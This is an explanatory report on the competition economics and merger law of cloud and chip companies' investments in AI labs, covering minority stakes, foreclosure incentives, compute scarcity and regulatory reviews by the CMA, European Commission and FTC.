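A takeover could also undo a lab's flexibility to use different companies' chips. A lab owned by a chip company would have good reasons to design its models for its owner's chips first, and might stop adapting them to others. Its models might run faster and more cheaply as a result. But if the owner's chips later fell behind, the lab would find it harder to switch, and other chip companies would have lost a customer that helped them improve.

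### What the car example may understate

In the car example, the main benefit of a merger is lower prices, but other benefits may matter more in AI. One is designing chips and models together. Chip designers have to guess what models will need several years later, and labs know more about this than anyone else. A lab owned by the chip company could share its plans freely, though other labs would then have more reason to hide theirs from the company.

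The gain could be large even when chips are scarce. If better design let the same chips produce 50% more answers, capacity in the earlier example would rise from 20 units to 30, and the joint firm would charge 70 without anyone building another data centre. Google, which trains and runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, is the best example of this approach, and Sacra considers it a possible source of cheaper AI. But Anthropic runs its models on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips without belonging to either company, and it has a small team working on its own chips. No public figures show how much more a lab would gain from full ownership.

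Funding is another possible benefit. Labs must commit to data centres years before they know how many customers they will have. A cloud company may be willing to take more of this risk than a bank, since it understands the business and can rent the capacity to others if the lab fails. Anthropic could probably manage without such an owner for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, and $69.8 billion of compute and lease commitments due over the following year. Investment firms, not cloud companies, led its $65 billion funding round in May. A smaller lab might not have these other sources of money.

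Suppliers can also finance capacity directly, as Broadcom, Google and Amazon have offered to do for Anthropic. Anthropic is also leasing data centres that outside partners will run, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. It expects the plan to replace expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, according to Nolan. This would move Anthropic down a row or two in the capacity table and could benefit its customers.

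It is less clear that the financing adds to the world's supply of compute. AI companies are competing for a limited supply of the fast memory that the chips need. Until manufacturers can make more, funding one lab may mostly take chips away from another. Over several years, the extra spending should encourage manufacturers to expand. An authority would have to judge how long that takes and whether other labs' customers lose out in the meantime.

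These benefits are more plausible in AI than the price cut in Spengler's example, and an authority shouldn't dismiss them just because they don't appear in markups. But labs already get some of each through contracts, loans and minority stakes. Japanese car makers, similarly, often own part of their suppliers, and Hahn describes their relationships as more cooperative than those of European car makers, who have pressed suppliers much harder on price. So the case for a takeover depends on what it would add to the arrangements labs already have.

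| Assumption in the car example | What happens in AI | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Each product needs a fixed amount of the input | Compute per answer depends on the model, the length of the answer and how busy the chips are | No |
| The buyer pays for each unit of the input | Training is a one-off cost; compute for customers is metered, but contracts set minimum payments | Partly |
| The supplier's margin raises the final price | It can for running models, and marketplace fees can too; for training it mainly reduces how much labs train | Partly |
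| Output can grow soon after a merger | Labs get more from each chip every year, but extra compute is expensive at short notice | Partly |
| The supplier doesn't sell the final product | Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell their own models; Nvidia has no frontier rival | No for the big clouds; yes for Nvidia |
| Companies compete mainly on price | Quality and speed of progress usually matter more | No |
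| Company accounts give a usable markup | Research costs, linked investments and marketplace sales distort it | No |
| The supplier earns a large margin on the input | The margins in the labs' compute contracts aren't public | Unknown |
| The firms need a merger to get the benefits | Contracts and minority stakes provide some of them | Unknown |

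## Does a minority stake work like a takeover?

A small stake without voting rights does much less than a takeover to lower prices, but it can still give a cloud company a reason to treat rival labs badly. Merger law often can't reach such a stake. The contracts that come with a stake can give the investor more influence than the shares do.

### Profits without votes

A takeover gives the buyer a claim on a company's profits and the power to decide what the company does. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) analysed the two separately, as financial interest and corporate control.

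A financial interest changes how the investor runs its own business. With 14.6% of Anthropic, Amazon gains 14.6 cents from every extra dollar of Anthropic's profit, so it has some reason to help Anthropic. A cloud company that controlled a lab could change how the lab behaves, for example by making it stop buying compute elsewhere or raise the price of a model that competes with the cloud company's own.

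Control combined with a small financial interest can be worse for customers than a full merger. Suppose a cloud company and a lab sell competing models and each earns 20 on a sale. If the cloud company owned the whole lab, it could not profit from withdrawing the lab's model, because it would lose 20 for each customer the lab lost and earn back at most 20 if that customer switched to its own model. If it controlled the lab but owned only 15% of it, it would lose only 3 per customer and would profit if more than 15% of those customers switched. Company law gives the other shareholders some protection against this, though a slightly higher price or a missed opportunity is harder to prove than a withdrawn product.

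Amazon's and Google's non-voting stakes in Anthropic are the opposite case.

### A small part of the price cut

In Spengler's example, the supplier's cost is 20. Its customer charges (100 + w)/2 when the input price is w, and earns (100 − w)²/4. Now suppose the supplier owns a share s of its customer's profit but has no say over the final price. It chooses w to maximise its own profit plus its share of the customer's:

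(w − 20)(100 − w)/2 + s(100 − w)²/4.

This is largest when

w = (120 − 100s)/(2 − s).

| Supplier's stake | Input price | Final price | Share of the full merger's price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 0% |
| 15% | 56.8 | 78.4 | 8% |
| 25% | 54.3 | 77.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 46.7 | 73.3 | 33% |
| 100% | 20 | 60 | 100% |

The last column equals s/(2 − s), so a partial stake always produces a smaller share of a takeover's price cut than its own size. When the supplier lowers the input price by a dollar, it loses a dollar on every unit it already sells, and if it owns 15% of the buyer, it gets only 15 cents of that back. If Amazon converted all its notes and owned 23.6% of Anthropic, the formula would still give a final price of about 77.3.

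A stake in the other direction, like the ones Japanese car makers hold in their suppliers, has even less effect. If the customer in this example owned 15% of its supplier, the supplier would raise its price from 60 to about 67. The customer would get about 7 back as a shareholder, so its real cost would stay at 60 and the final price at 80.

These figures assume that the supplier charges a simple price per unit. If a contract has already removed the double margin, the stake can't reduce it further. The stake might also lead the investor and the lab to sign a better contract, but an authority would need evidence that they wouldn't have signed it otherwise.

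### A stronger reason to refuse rivals

A cloud company doesn't need votes in a lab to refuse compute to that lab's rivals, because it already decides whom it supplies. It only needs a reason. In the earlier formula for refusal, u was the supplier's margin, m the downstream firm's (here the lab's) and d the diversion ratio. A supplier with a stake gets only a share s of m, so refusal pays if

d(u + sm) > u, or equivalently d > u/(u + sm).

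The table gives the diversion ratio that would make refusal profitable when u is 40.

| Supplier's stake in the lab | If the lab earns 20 a sale | If the lab earns 200 a sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never profitable | Never profitable |
| 15% | 93% | 57% |
| 100% | 67% | 17% |

With a thin margin, a 15% stake gives the supplier little reason to refuse to supply the rival, since almost every customer the rival lost would have to move to the lab for refusal to be profitable. Refusal could be profitable with a large margin even if more than two fifths of those customers went elsewhere. Labs seem to earn a lot on each sale compared with the cost of the compute behind it, so the right-hand column is probably closer to AI, although nobody outside the companies knows the suppliers' margins.

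A stake also gives the supplier a reason to charge the rival more. If half of the rival's lost sales would move to the lab, a full merger effectively raises the supplier's cost of serving the rival by 10 a unit when the lab earns 20 a sale, and by 100 when it earns 200. A 15% stake raises it by 1.5 and 15.

### Owning part of two rivals

An investor with shares in both labs loses some profit when it harms either one. If the supplier owns a share s of the lab it favours and t of the lab it refuses, and both labs earn m on each sale, refusal pays only if

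d(u + sm) > u + tm.

Equal stakes in both labs would make refusal unprofitable at any diversion ratio below 100%, but the actual stakes aren't equal. Amazon owned an estimated 2% of OpenAI in March 2026. With margins of 40 and 200, that stake would raise the diversion ratio Amazon needs to profit from refusing OpenAI from 58% to 64%. A 6% stake would raise it to 75%. Microsoft's estimated 1.3% stake in Anthropic protects Anthropic much less. Because Microsoft also owns an estimated 23% of OpenAI, the diversion ratio it needs to profit from refusing Anthropic would rise only from 47% to 50%.

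Stakes in two competing labs can cause a different problem, because the investor would prefer the labs to compete less. When one lab cuts its price to win a customer from the other, an investor with equal shares in both gains nothing from the switch and loses from the lower price.

Whether the labs would act on that preference is uncertain. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019) argued that the empirical work behind the debate was poorly tied to theory and that how ownership turns into control was unsettled. *Common Ownership and Minority Shareholding* argues, however, that holdings commonly thought passive can still influence competition. Non-voting shares make this less likely, since the investor can't threaten to vote out a lab's directors. But a cloud company can also put pressure on a lab in ways that most shareholders can't.

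### Influence by contract

An exclusive contract can shut out competitors without any shares changing hands. If a lab promises to buy all its compute from one cloud company, other cloud companies lose that customer for the length of the contract. If a cloud company promises one lab most of its newest chips, other labs have to look for chips elsewhere.

Spending commitments can have a similar effect. Suppose a lab needs 100 units of compute and has promised to pay one supplier for 80, whether or not it uses them. Another supplier could offer compute at half the price and still win only the remaining 20 units, because the lab pays nothing extra to use the first 80. The commitment may have persuaded the supplier to build the data centre, so it isn't necessarily harmful. A lab whose needs are growing quickly also has more business left for new suppliers.

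A veto lets an investor block particular decisions, such as a partnership with one of its competitors. A board seat gives it a vote on strategy and access to confidential plans. An investor can negotiate either right with a small stake, and a supply contract can include a veto even if the supplier owns no shares.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the best-documented example. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it was for years OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier and had an exclusive licence to most of its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft's hold over compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.

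In early 2023, OpenAI also discussed a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision leaves out too much to show whether Microsoft stopped it. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

### The UK's three levels of control

UK law recognises three levels of control, and a company that reaches any of them may have carried out a merger.

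- Material influence is the ability to influence a company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market.
- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes.
- Legal control is a controlling interest, normally more than half of the votes.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that moving to a higher level also counts, but gaining more influence within the same level does not. The CMA considers votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts together to decide which level an investor has reached. In AI cases, it asks whether a lab depends so heavily on a supplier that the supplier can influence the lab's commercial policy.

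The deal must also be large enough. When the CMA reviewed the partnerships with Anthropic in 2024, this meant that either the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the two companies together had at least 25% of the UK supply of some product or service. The CMA has four months to start an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the important facts become known, whichever is later.

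### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the board reinstated him within days. These events raised the question of whether Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control of OpenAI. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft received less than an hour's notice, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events around his dismissal and return. It also cited OpenAI's decisions against Microsoft's interests, including finding new investors and other sources of compute.

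But the CMA did find that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since its first investment in 2019, although OpenAI initially denied this. Because Microsoft had not moved from material influence to a higher level of control, there was no new merger to review.

The CMA couldn't review the 2019 investment either. It had not investigated at the time because OpenAI wasn't yet selling anything in the UK, and by the time the investment looked important, the deadline had long passed. As the CMA pointed out, it therefore did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

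The contracts also changed during the investigation. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal on new compute, but it remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API sales to software developers. The CMA gave particular weight to this change. According to TLT's *AI Brief* (2026), the companies have since moved to a non-exclusive arrangement. Microsoft's influence has probably fallen as a result, even though it still owns a large part of OpenAI.

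### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. When it published *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* in September 2024, Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA could find no product for which the companies had a combined share of 25%. It added that compute contracts, distribution agreements and Amazon's right to be consulted on important business issues could contribute to material influence in some cases.

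CCIA (2024), a technology trade group, had argued that Amazon couldn't have such influence because it held a minority stake, Anthropic remained a separate company and the deal wasn't exclusive. The Microsoft decision shows that the first two points can't settle the matter, since both were also true of OpenAI, but the lack of exclusivity is a better argument.

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, it had no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to be consulted. Anthropic bought more of its compute from Amazon than from Google and sold its models through several channels. No agreement required Anthropic to get Google's consent for its decisions, and the companies' contact was mostly about technical matters. The law firm Weil considered the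 non-exclusive contracts central to the decision.

Both partnerships have grown much larger since then, so the CMA would have to reassess Google's relationship with Anthropic if a new deal came before it. It might reach the same conclusion, because Anthropic still has several suppliers and now has much more money of its own.

Anthropic's size would be less of an obstacle now. The UK turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would be well above the threshold even if only 1% of that came from the UK. The UK also added a test that can allow the CMA to review a deal when one company already has at least a third of a market, even if the other doesn't compete in it. But if Amazon already had material influence by 2024, the CMA could again find that later investments hadn't changed the level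 of control.

### Hiring the team

In Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection, the CMA instead had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which under UK law means some or all of the activities of a business.

Microsoft argued that it had only hired people in a competitive labour market. It said that employees had chosen individually to accept its job offers, and that no offer depended on anyone else accepting. Inflection had kept its chatbot, Pi, and the rights to its technology, and could license them to others.

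The CMA rejected this argument in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately. Nearly the whole team had moved, bringing its shared knowledge and plans, and Microsoft had paid Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA reasoned that AI technology soon becomes obsolete without the people who develop it. The team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence.

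Microsoft's stake in OpenAI also affected the market shares in this case. Because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business. It found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbots, with Inflection contributing less than 5 percentage points.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and competitors didn't regard it as much of a threat. The CMA assessed only the loss of competition between the companies, so we can learn little about foreclosure from the decision.

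### A narrower UK test?

The UK government's *Refining Our Competition Regime* (2026) proposes limiting what the CMA can consider when it looks for material influence or de facto control. Hogan Lovells' *Going for growth* lists the permitted factors as shares or votes (for example, at least 15%), board rights, special votes or vetoes, access to confidential strategic information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements.

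Amazon's 14.6% and Google's 13.4% stakes are just below the proposal's 15% example. But compute contracts would still count, so the CMA might still be able to review these partnerships. The proposal could stop the CMA from relying on an investor's expertise and standing in the industry, which it considered in Google's case. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response supports the vast majority of the wider package. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* reports that the government intends to proceed through a Competition Reform Bill.

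Google also faces stricter rules in the UK. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK competition update* explains that the CMA has designated Google and Apple as having "strategic market status", so they must report certain deals and wait before completing them. This generally applies once a designated company's holding reaches 15% of the shares or votes, so a modest increase in Google's stake in Anthropic could trigger the requirement.

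### Decisive influence in the EU

The European Commission can review a deal only if it brings a lasting change of control, which EU law defines as the possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company. This is a stricter test than material influence. A minority shareholder can have decisive influence through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Ordinary investor protections, such as a veto over winding up the company, aren't enough. A long-term supply contract or loan can contribute to control if it creates strong economic dependence and comes with shares or other structural links.

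In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Amazon and Google have even less formal power over Anthropic. Some national laws also cover stakes that don't give control. Germany can review a stake of 25%, or a smaller one that gives the investor significant influence over competition.

The Commission's draft guidelines of April 2026 would give small stakes more weight. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), they would allow a non-controlling stake above 5% to support a finding of harm by itself. But guidelines can't extend the Commission's power to deals that don't change control, so the rule would presumably matter when an investor made another acquisition. If Google tried to buy another AI lab, for instance, the Commission could consider how Google's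 stake in Anthropic added to the harm.

The Commission agreed with the CMA that the Inflection deal was a merger but couldn't review it. Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the EU's thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case anyway, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

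### Any part of the stock

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, can apply to a minority stake that doesn't give the buyer control. It covers the purchase of "any part" of another company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially.

In the leading case, a supplier owned part of its customer. By 1919 the chemical company du Pont had bought about 23% of General Motors, which became a major buyer of its paints and fabrics. The US government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled the stake illegal because it had helped du Pont win that business at competitors' expense. The Court allowed the government to judge the stake by the threat it posed when the suit began, three decades after the purchase. An American authority would therefore not face the deadline that prevented the CMA from reviewing Microsoft's 2019 investment.

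However, du Pont's shares carried votes. Section 7 exempts stock bought "solely for investment", provided the owner doesn't use it "by voting or otherwise" to reduce competition. Holding non-voting shares helps an investor argue that the exemption applies. But Amazon tied its latest investment in Anthropic to compute milestones, which makes it harder to argue that investment was its only purpose. US officials have also long treated a shareholder's competing with the company as a possible sign that the shareholder isn't passive. It remains uncertain how a court would apply the exemption to an AI lab's supplier.

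Companies must notify the US authorities before completing large purchases of voting shares, but generally not for shares that can't vote for directors. Passive investors with up to 10% of the votes are also exempt. An exclusive licence can count as a purchase of assets that needs a filing, while a non-exclusive one like Microsoft's with Inflection usually doesn't. The authorities can still challenge a deal that didn't need a filing, but they have to find out about it and request the documents themselves.

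Lina Khan opened an inquiry into AI partnerships as chair of the Federal Trade Commission. In November 2026, Lichtenberg reported Khan's view that these stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Such an inquiry can uncover terms that the companies never announced. Google's right to be consulted by Anthropic was in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon.

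## Could a cloud or chip company gain by shutting out rival labs?

While compute is scarce, a cloud company could profit from shutting out a rival lab, but the public evidence doesn't show that any has done so. It could withhold compute from the rival, or favour other models over the rival's in its marketplace. It could also secure a lab's business for itself, so that competing clouds and chip makers lose an important customer. Each route has to pass the test of ability, incentive and effect.

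### What the FTC staff study found

Khan's inquiry covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. It sent orders in January 2024 to the five companies, which supplied information until September. FTC staff published their findings a year after the orders in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

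By then, the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two labs, according to the FTC. The table lists the main rights that staff found in the contracts. Not every partnership included all of them, and staff removed so many confidential details that readers often can't tell which company a finding concerns.

| Contract term | What staff found | How it could affect rivals |
|---|---|---|
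| Equity and revenue | Cloud companies received shares or profit rights, and some of the lab's revenue | The cloud company earns more when its partner wins customers |
| Spending commitments | Labs agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud | Other clouds have less business to compete for |
| Exclusivity and parity | At least one lab couldn't release a model through its own service before its partner's cloud had it | The lab has less freedom to favour other sales channels |
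| Discounted compute | Some discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones | Other labs may pay more for the same capacity |
| Technical access | Some cloud companies could use the lab's models and research, and some engineers worked inside the partner company | The cloud company can improve its own models faster |
| Business information | At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue | The cloud company can plan around its partner's sales |

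The documents also show that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and that at least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. These terms make it harder to treat the investor as a neutral supplier, even if a lab might knowingly accept them in return for money and compute.

Staff named several possible harms. Cloud companies might limit other labs' access to compute, the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineers in a few companies, and labs might find it harder to switch cloud providers. The cloud companies might also use their partners' confidential information to compete against those partners. But staff wrote that measuring the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study. They had collected documents only from the partners, not from the labs and cloud companies that the partnerships might have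 harmed.

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) supported publishing the study but objected to the part about possible harms. Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair a few days later, called that part speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Three partnerships are too few to support predictions about the industry, but the objection doesn't weaken the findings on contract terms, which came from the companies' own documents.

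### Who controls the compute?

A supplier can shut out a lab only if the lab can't get enough compute elsewhere. Market shares are a rough guide to whether it can. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* give the 2025 shares in the table below. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon lost three percentage points and Google gained three in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The last column applies those changes to the shares from a year earlier.

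| | Third quarter 2025 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | About 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 21% | About 20% or slightly less |
| Google | 13% | 14% | About 16% |
| All three | 63% (published total) | 63% | About 62% |
| Whole market | $107 billion | $119 billion | $168 billion |

CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* put the three companies' combined share at 67%. That is higher than the individual figures add up to, so CRN's figure may cover a narrower part of the market.

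No cloud company is close to a monopoly by these figures. But the figures cover all the cloud services that businesses buy, including ordinary storage and web hosting, and a company can sell a lot of those without having many AI chips to spare. The ranking also measures sales to customers rather than control of chips. Anthropic, for example, entered the top ten in the third quarter even though it rents much of its compute from companies ranked above it. A lab that wants to train a frontier model needs a huge number of closely connected chips, so it probably has fewer suppliers to choose from than the table suggests.

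Market shares for AI chips are harder to measure because Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves. In 2024 the brokerage Mizuho estimated that Nvidia had between 70% and 95% of the market. That estimate is too old to count as a current share, but *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍) still described Nvidia as dominant in its account of the October 2026 inquiry. AMD has since signed deals worth billions of dollars with several labs and cloud companies, and Broadcom helps Google design its chips.

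Another reason Nvidia's position is stronger than any single cloud company's is that its programming platform, CUDA, works only with Nvidia chips, so a developer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite some software. Cloud companies also need Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia delayed deliveries to one of them, that company's AI customers would have to wait too.

Nvidia has little reason to shut out a lab, since it has no competing frontier model. It has a stronger reason to disadvantage companies that design competing chips, including Google and Amazon. An authority that looked only for harm to labs could miss harm to these chip designers.

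Existing contracts limit all of these companies. Amazon can't simply withdraw capacity it has promised to a lab for ten years. It has much more freedom over capacity it hasn't sold yet, such as the first deliveries of a new chip. A lab that gets the chip a few months late might lose customers even if its supplier never breaks a contract.

### What if someone else is waiting for the chips?

The earlier refusal formula assumes that a supplier earns nothing from the capacity it refuses to sell to a rival, except when the rival's customers move to the favoured lab. In a shortage, another buyer may take that capacity at once. The supplier then loses only the difference between what the rival would have paid and what the new buyer pays.

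Let v be the supplier's margin on each unit it sells to the new customer. As before, u is its margin on sales to the rival, m is the favoured lab's margin, s is the supplier's stake in that lab and d is the diversion ratio. For each unit of compute the supplier refuses to sell the rival, the favoured lab needs d units to serve the customers it gains. The supplier can sell the other 1 − d units to the new customer. Refusal pays if

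d(u + sm) + (1 − d)v > u, or equivalently d > (u − v)/(u − v + sm).

The table shows the diversion ratio that would make refusal profitable when u is 40.

| Margin from the new customer | 15% stake in a lab that earns 200 a sale | Full ownership of a lab that earns 20 a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (capacity stays idle) | 57% | 67% |
| 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 17% |
| 40 (same as the rival paid) | Above 0% | Above 0% |

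If the new customer pays as much as the rival would have, the supplier loses no money by refusing the rival, and it gains if even a few of the rival's customers move to its lab. That gain still depends on the rival being unable to find the compute elsewhere, which is more likely in a shortage but not certain.

A shortage also changes who gets hurt. If the new customer is a third lab, that lab can serve more people, and some of the rival's customers will probably switch to it instead of the favoured lab. Total compute stays the same, so people may get about as many answers as before, but they lose a choice of model, which matters most if the rival's model was unusually good or cheap. If the new customer isn't an AI lab, the supply of AI also falls.

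Foreclosure is also hard to distinguish from ordinary rationing. Suppose Google has too few TPUs for both Gemini and Anthropic. Google earns the profit on the final product from a chip that runs Gemini, but only the rent and a small share of Anthropic's profit from a chip it rents to Anthropic. It might therefore keep the chip for Gemini even if none of Anthropic's customers would switch to Gemini. Anthropic would be short of compute whatever Google's motive, and in a merger review that motive would matter less than whether the deal made Google more likely to choose its own lab.

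### How scarce is compute?

Internal documents in the FTC study describe a severe GPU shortage in 2023. One cloud company wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups, which needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't commit to long contracts. A company also complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its GPUs, "driving hoarding behavior". Startups could therefore go without compute even if no cloud company was trying to weaken them.

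Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, and the shortage seems to have continued. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) linked to a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expected AI demand to exceed the capacity of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, through 2027. Cloud companies have good reasons to tell investors that demand is strong, so these statements alone don't prove a shortage. But Anthropic's willingness to pay much more for short-term compute is consistent with them.

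The FTC study also contains some evidence that cloud companies can reuse capacity. One of them concluded that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally. The company was planning for a default rather than considering whether to refuse a rival, but the bottom rows of the table are based on the same assumption that it could find another use for the chips.

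Some capacity is harder to resell. Microsoft built a supercomputer specifically to train OpenAI's models, and another lab might have to adapt its software to use it. If a cloud company cut off one lab, other customers might also worry about depending on it and move some of their work elsewhere, a loss the formula leaves out. Those that can't move during a shortage may do so once more capacity is available.

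### Could one company tie up a lab?

Customer foreclosure works only if the lost customer is hard to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic may be that hard for compute suppliers to replace, since AIStockWire attributed 89% of $1.57 trillion in signed AI contracts to the two labs. A supplier that lost either one could have fewer customers over which to spread the cost of designing chips and building data centres.

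But Anthropic has not committed most of its spending to any single cloud company. Its minimum commitment to Google is about 14% of its total compute and infrastructure commitments, and its minimum to Amazon is about 12%. These contracts would also survive a takeover, so if Amazon bought Anthropic, Anthropic would still owe Google the rest of its minimum payments. Amazon could move Anthropic's new business to its own cloud, but it would pay twice if it left Google's capacity unused.

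Losing a lab as a customer may hurt chip makers more than clouds, because chip makers also benefit from the lab's advice. If Nvidia bought Anthropic and stopped adapting Claude to other chips, Amazon would probably suffer more than Google. Google could still use Gemini to test and improve its TPUs, while Amazon would have to rely on its own Nova models and other customers.

A partnership can also help a chip maker enter the market. The FTC study found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership partly because it would stop a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips. If a lab would otherwise have used only Nvidia's chips, a deal like this would give customers a second source. The same contract could later become a barrier to entry if it kept the lab from trying a third supplier's chips.

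Switching cloud providers can be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving some of them 17 months later. That was only one early migration, and a lab that already uses several suppliers might move faster.

### Favouring one lab's models

A cloud company that runs a marketplace can help a model without removing its competitors, by showing it first, discounting it or connecting it more smoothly to the company's other products. Gail Slater, a former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, has warned that a dominant cloud company might favour its own AI in these ways or give it better access to compute (quoted in Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*).

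A cloud company's incentive to shut out a rival lab depends on what it earns from each model. Suppose a customer spends 100 on an outside lab's model. The cloud company's marketplace keeps 16, and the lab pays the cloud company 30 for compute, which leaves the lab with 54. The cloud company makes a profit of 10 on that compute, so it earns 26 in total. If the customer chose the cloud company's own model instead, the company would collect the full 100, spend 20 on compute and earn 80.

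If the cloud company makes the outside model less attractive, it loses 26 for each customer who leaves that model and earns 80 for each of them who switches to its own. It gains if more than about 33% of the customers who leave make that switch. If it owns 15% of the lab, it also loses its share of the lab's profit, about 8 for each customer who leaves, and the threshold rises to about 43%. The stake therefore gives the lab some protection against the cloud company favoring its own models.

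The stake also gives the cloud company a reason to steer customers from unrelated labs to its partner, but a weaker one. It would earn about 34 from a customer who moved to the partner, compared with 26 before the move, so it would have to keep about 76% of the customers who left the unrelated labs to profit. These numbers are only illustrative, apart from the 16, which is close to the reported fee for 2025. They suggest that an authority should worry more about a cloud company's own models than about its partner's, if its own are good enough to win customers.

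The FTC study found that at least one cloud company tracked how often customers used its own models compared with outside ones, and used this information in business decisions. The company could therefore see when a competitor's model was succeeding and respond before anyone outside knew. A shop would also track its sales and use them in decisions, so this isn't evidence of unfair treatment.

Labs can avoid an unfavourable marketplace by selling directly or through another cloud. Anthropic makes more than half of its sales directly, but no published figure shows how much it would lose if one marketplace treated it badly. A customer with a long Amazon contract may prefer to buy everything there, even if Claude is available elsewhere. Parity terms can also make it harder for a lab to attract customers away from a marketplace, because they can stop it from offering a newer or much better model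 through its own service.

### When Anthropic cut off Windsurf

The clearest refusal to supply in this industry came from a lab rather than a cloud company. Windsurf made a coding tool that let programmers use Claude and other models. In spring 2025, the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In June, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive.

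Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to use it for lasting customers. Both explanations may be true. If other customers were waiting for the same capacity, Anthropic lost little revenue by refusing Windsurf, as in the last row of the scarcity table.

Windsurf users could still reach Claude with their own Anthropic accounts, and Windsurf looked for capacity from other companies that sold the model. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive, and Cognition, another AI company, bought the rest. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

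The episode shows that a lab can withdraw an important model within days and that a planned takeover can trigger the decision. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have shut out Anthropic after buying Windsurf. If the purchase had gone through, a study of supply links might have recorded that OpenAI bought one of Anthropic's customers and that the customer then stopped buying from Anthropic. This would have looked like customer foreclosure, even though Anthropic had ended the relationship itself.

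Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, so it already had a reason to treat Windsurf as a competitor. The public facts aren't enough to separate that reason from the other two, or to tell how many programmers switched tools because of the restriction.

### Nvidia and Arm

Nvidia's own deals are a better guide to how authorities judge a supplier that rivals depend on. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, which designs the basic architecture of processors and licenses it to chip makers, including many of Nvidia's competitors. The FTC sued to stop the deal in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it in February 2022.

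The FTC argued that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken competitors in networking chips, processors for cloud companies and computers for driver assistance. It also feared that Nvidia would see confidential plans these competitors shared with Arm, and that Arm would stop developing technology that didn't suit Nvidia.

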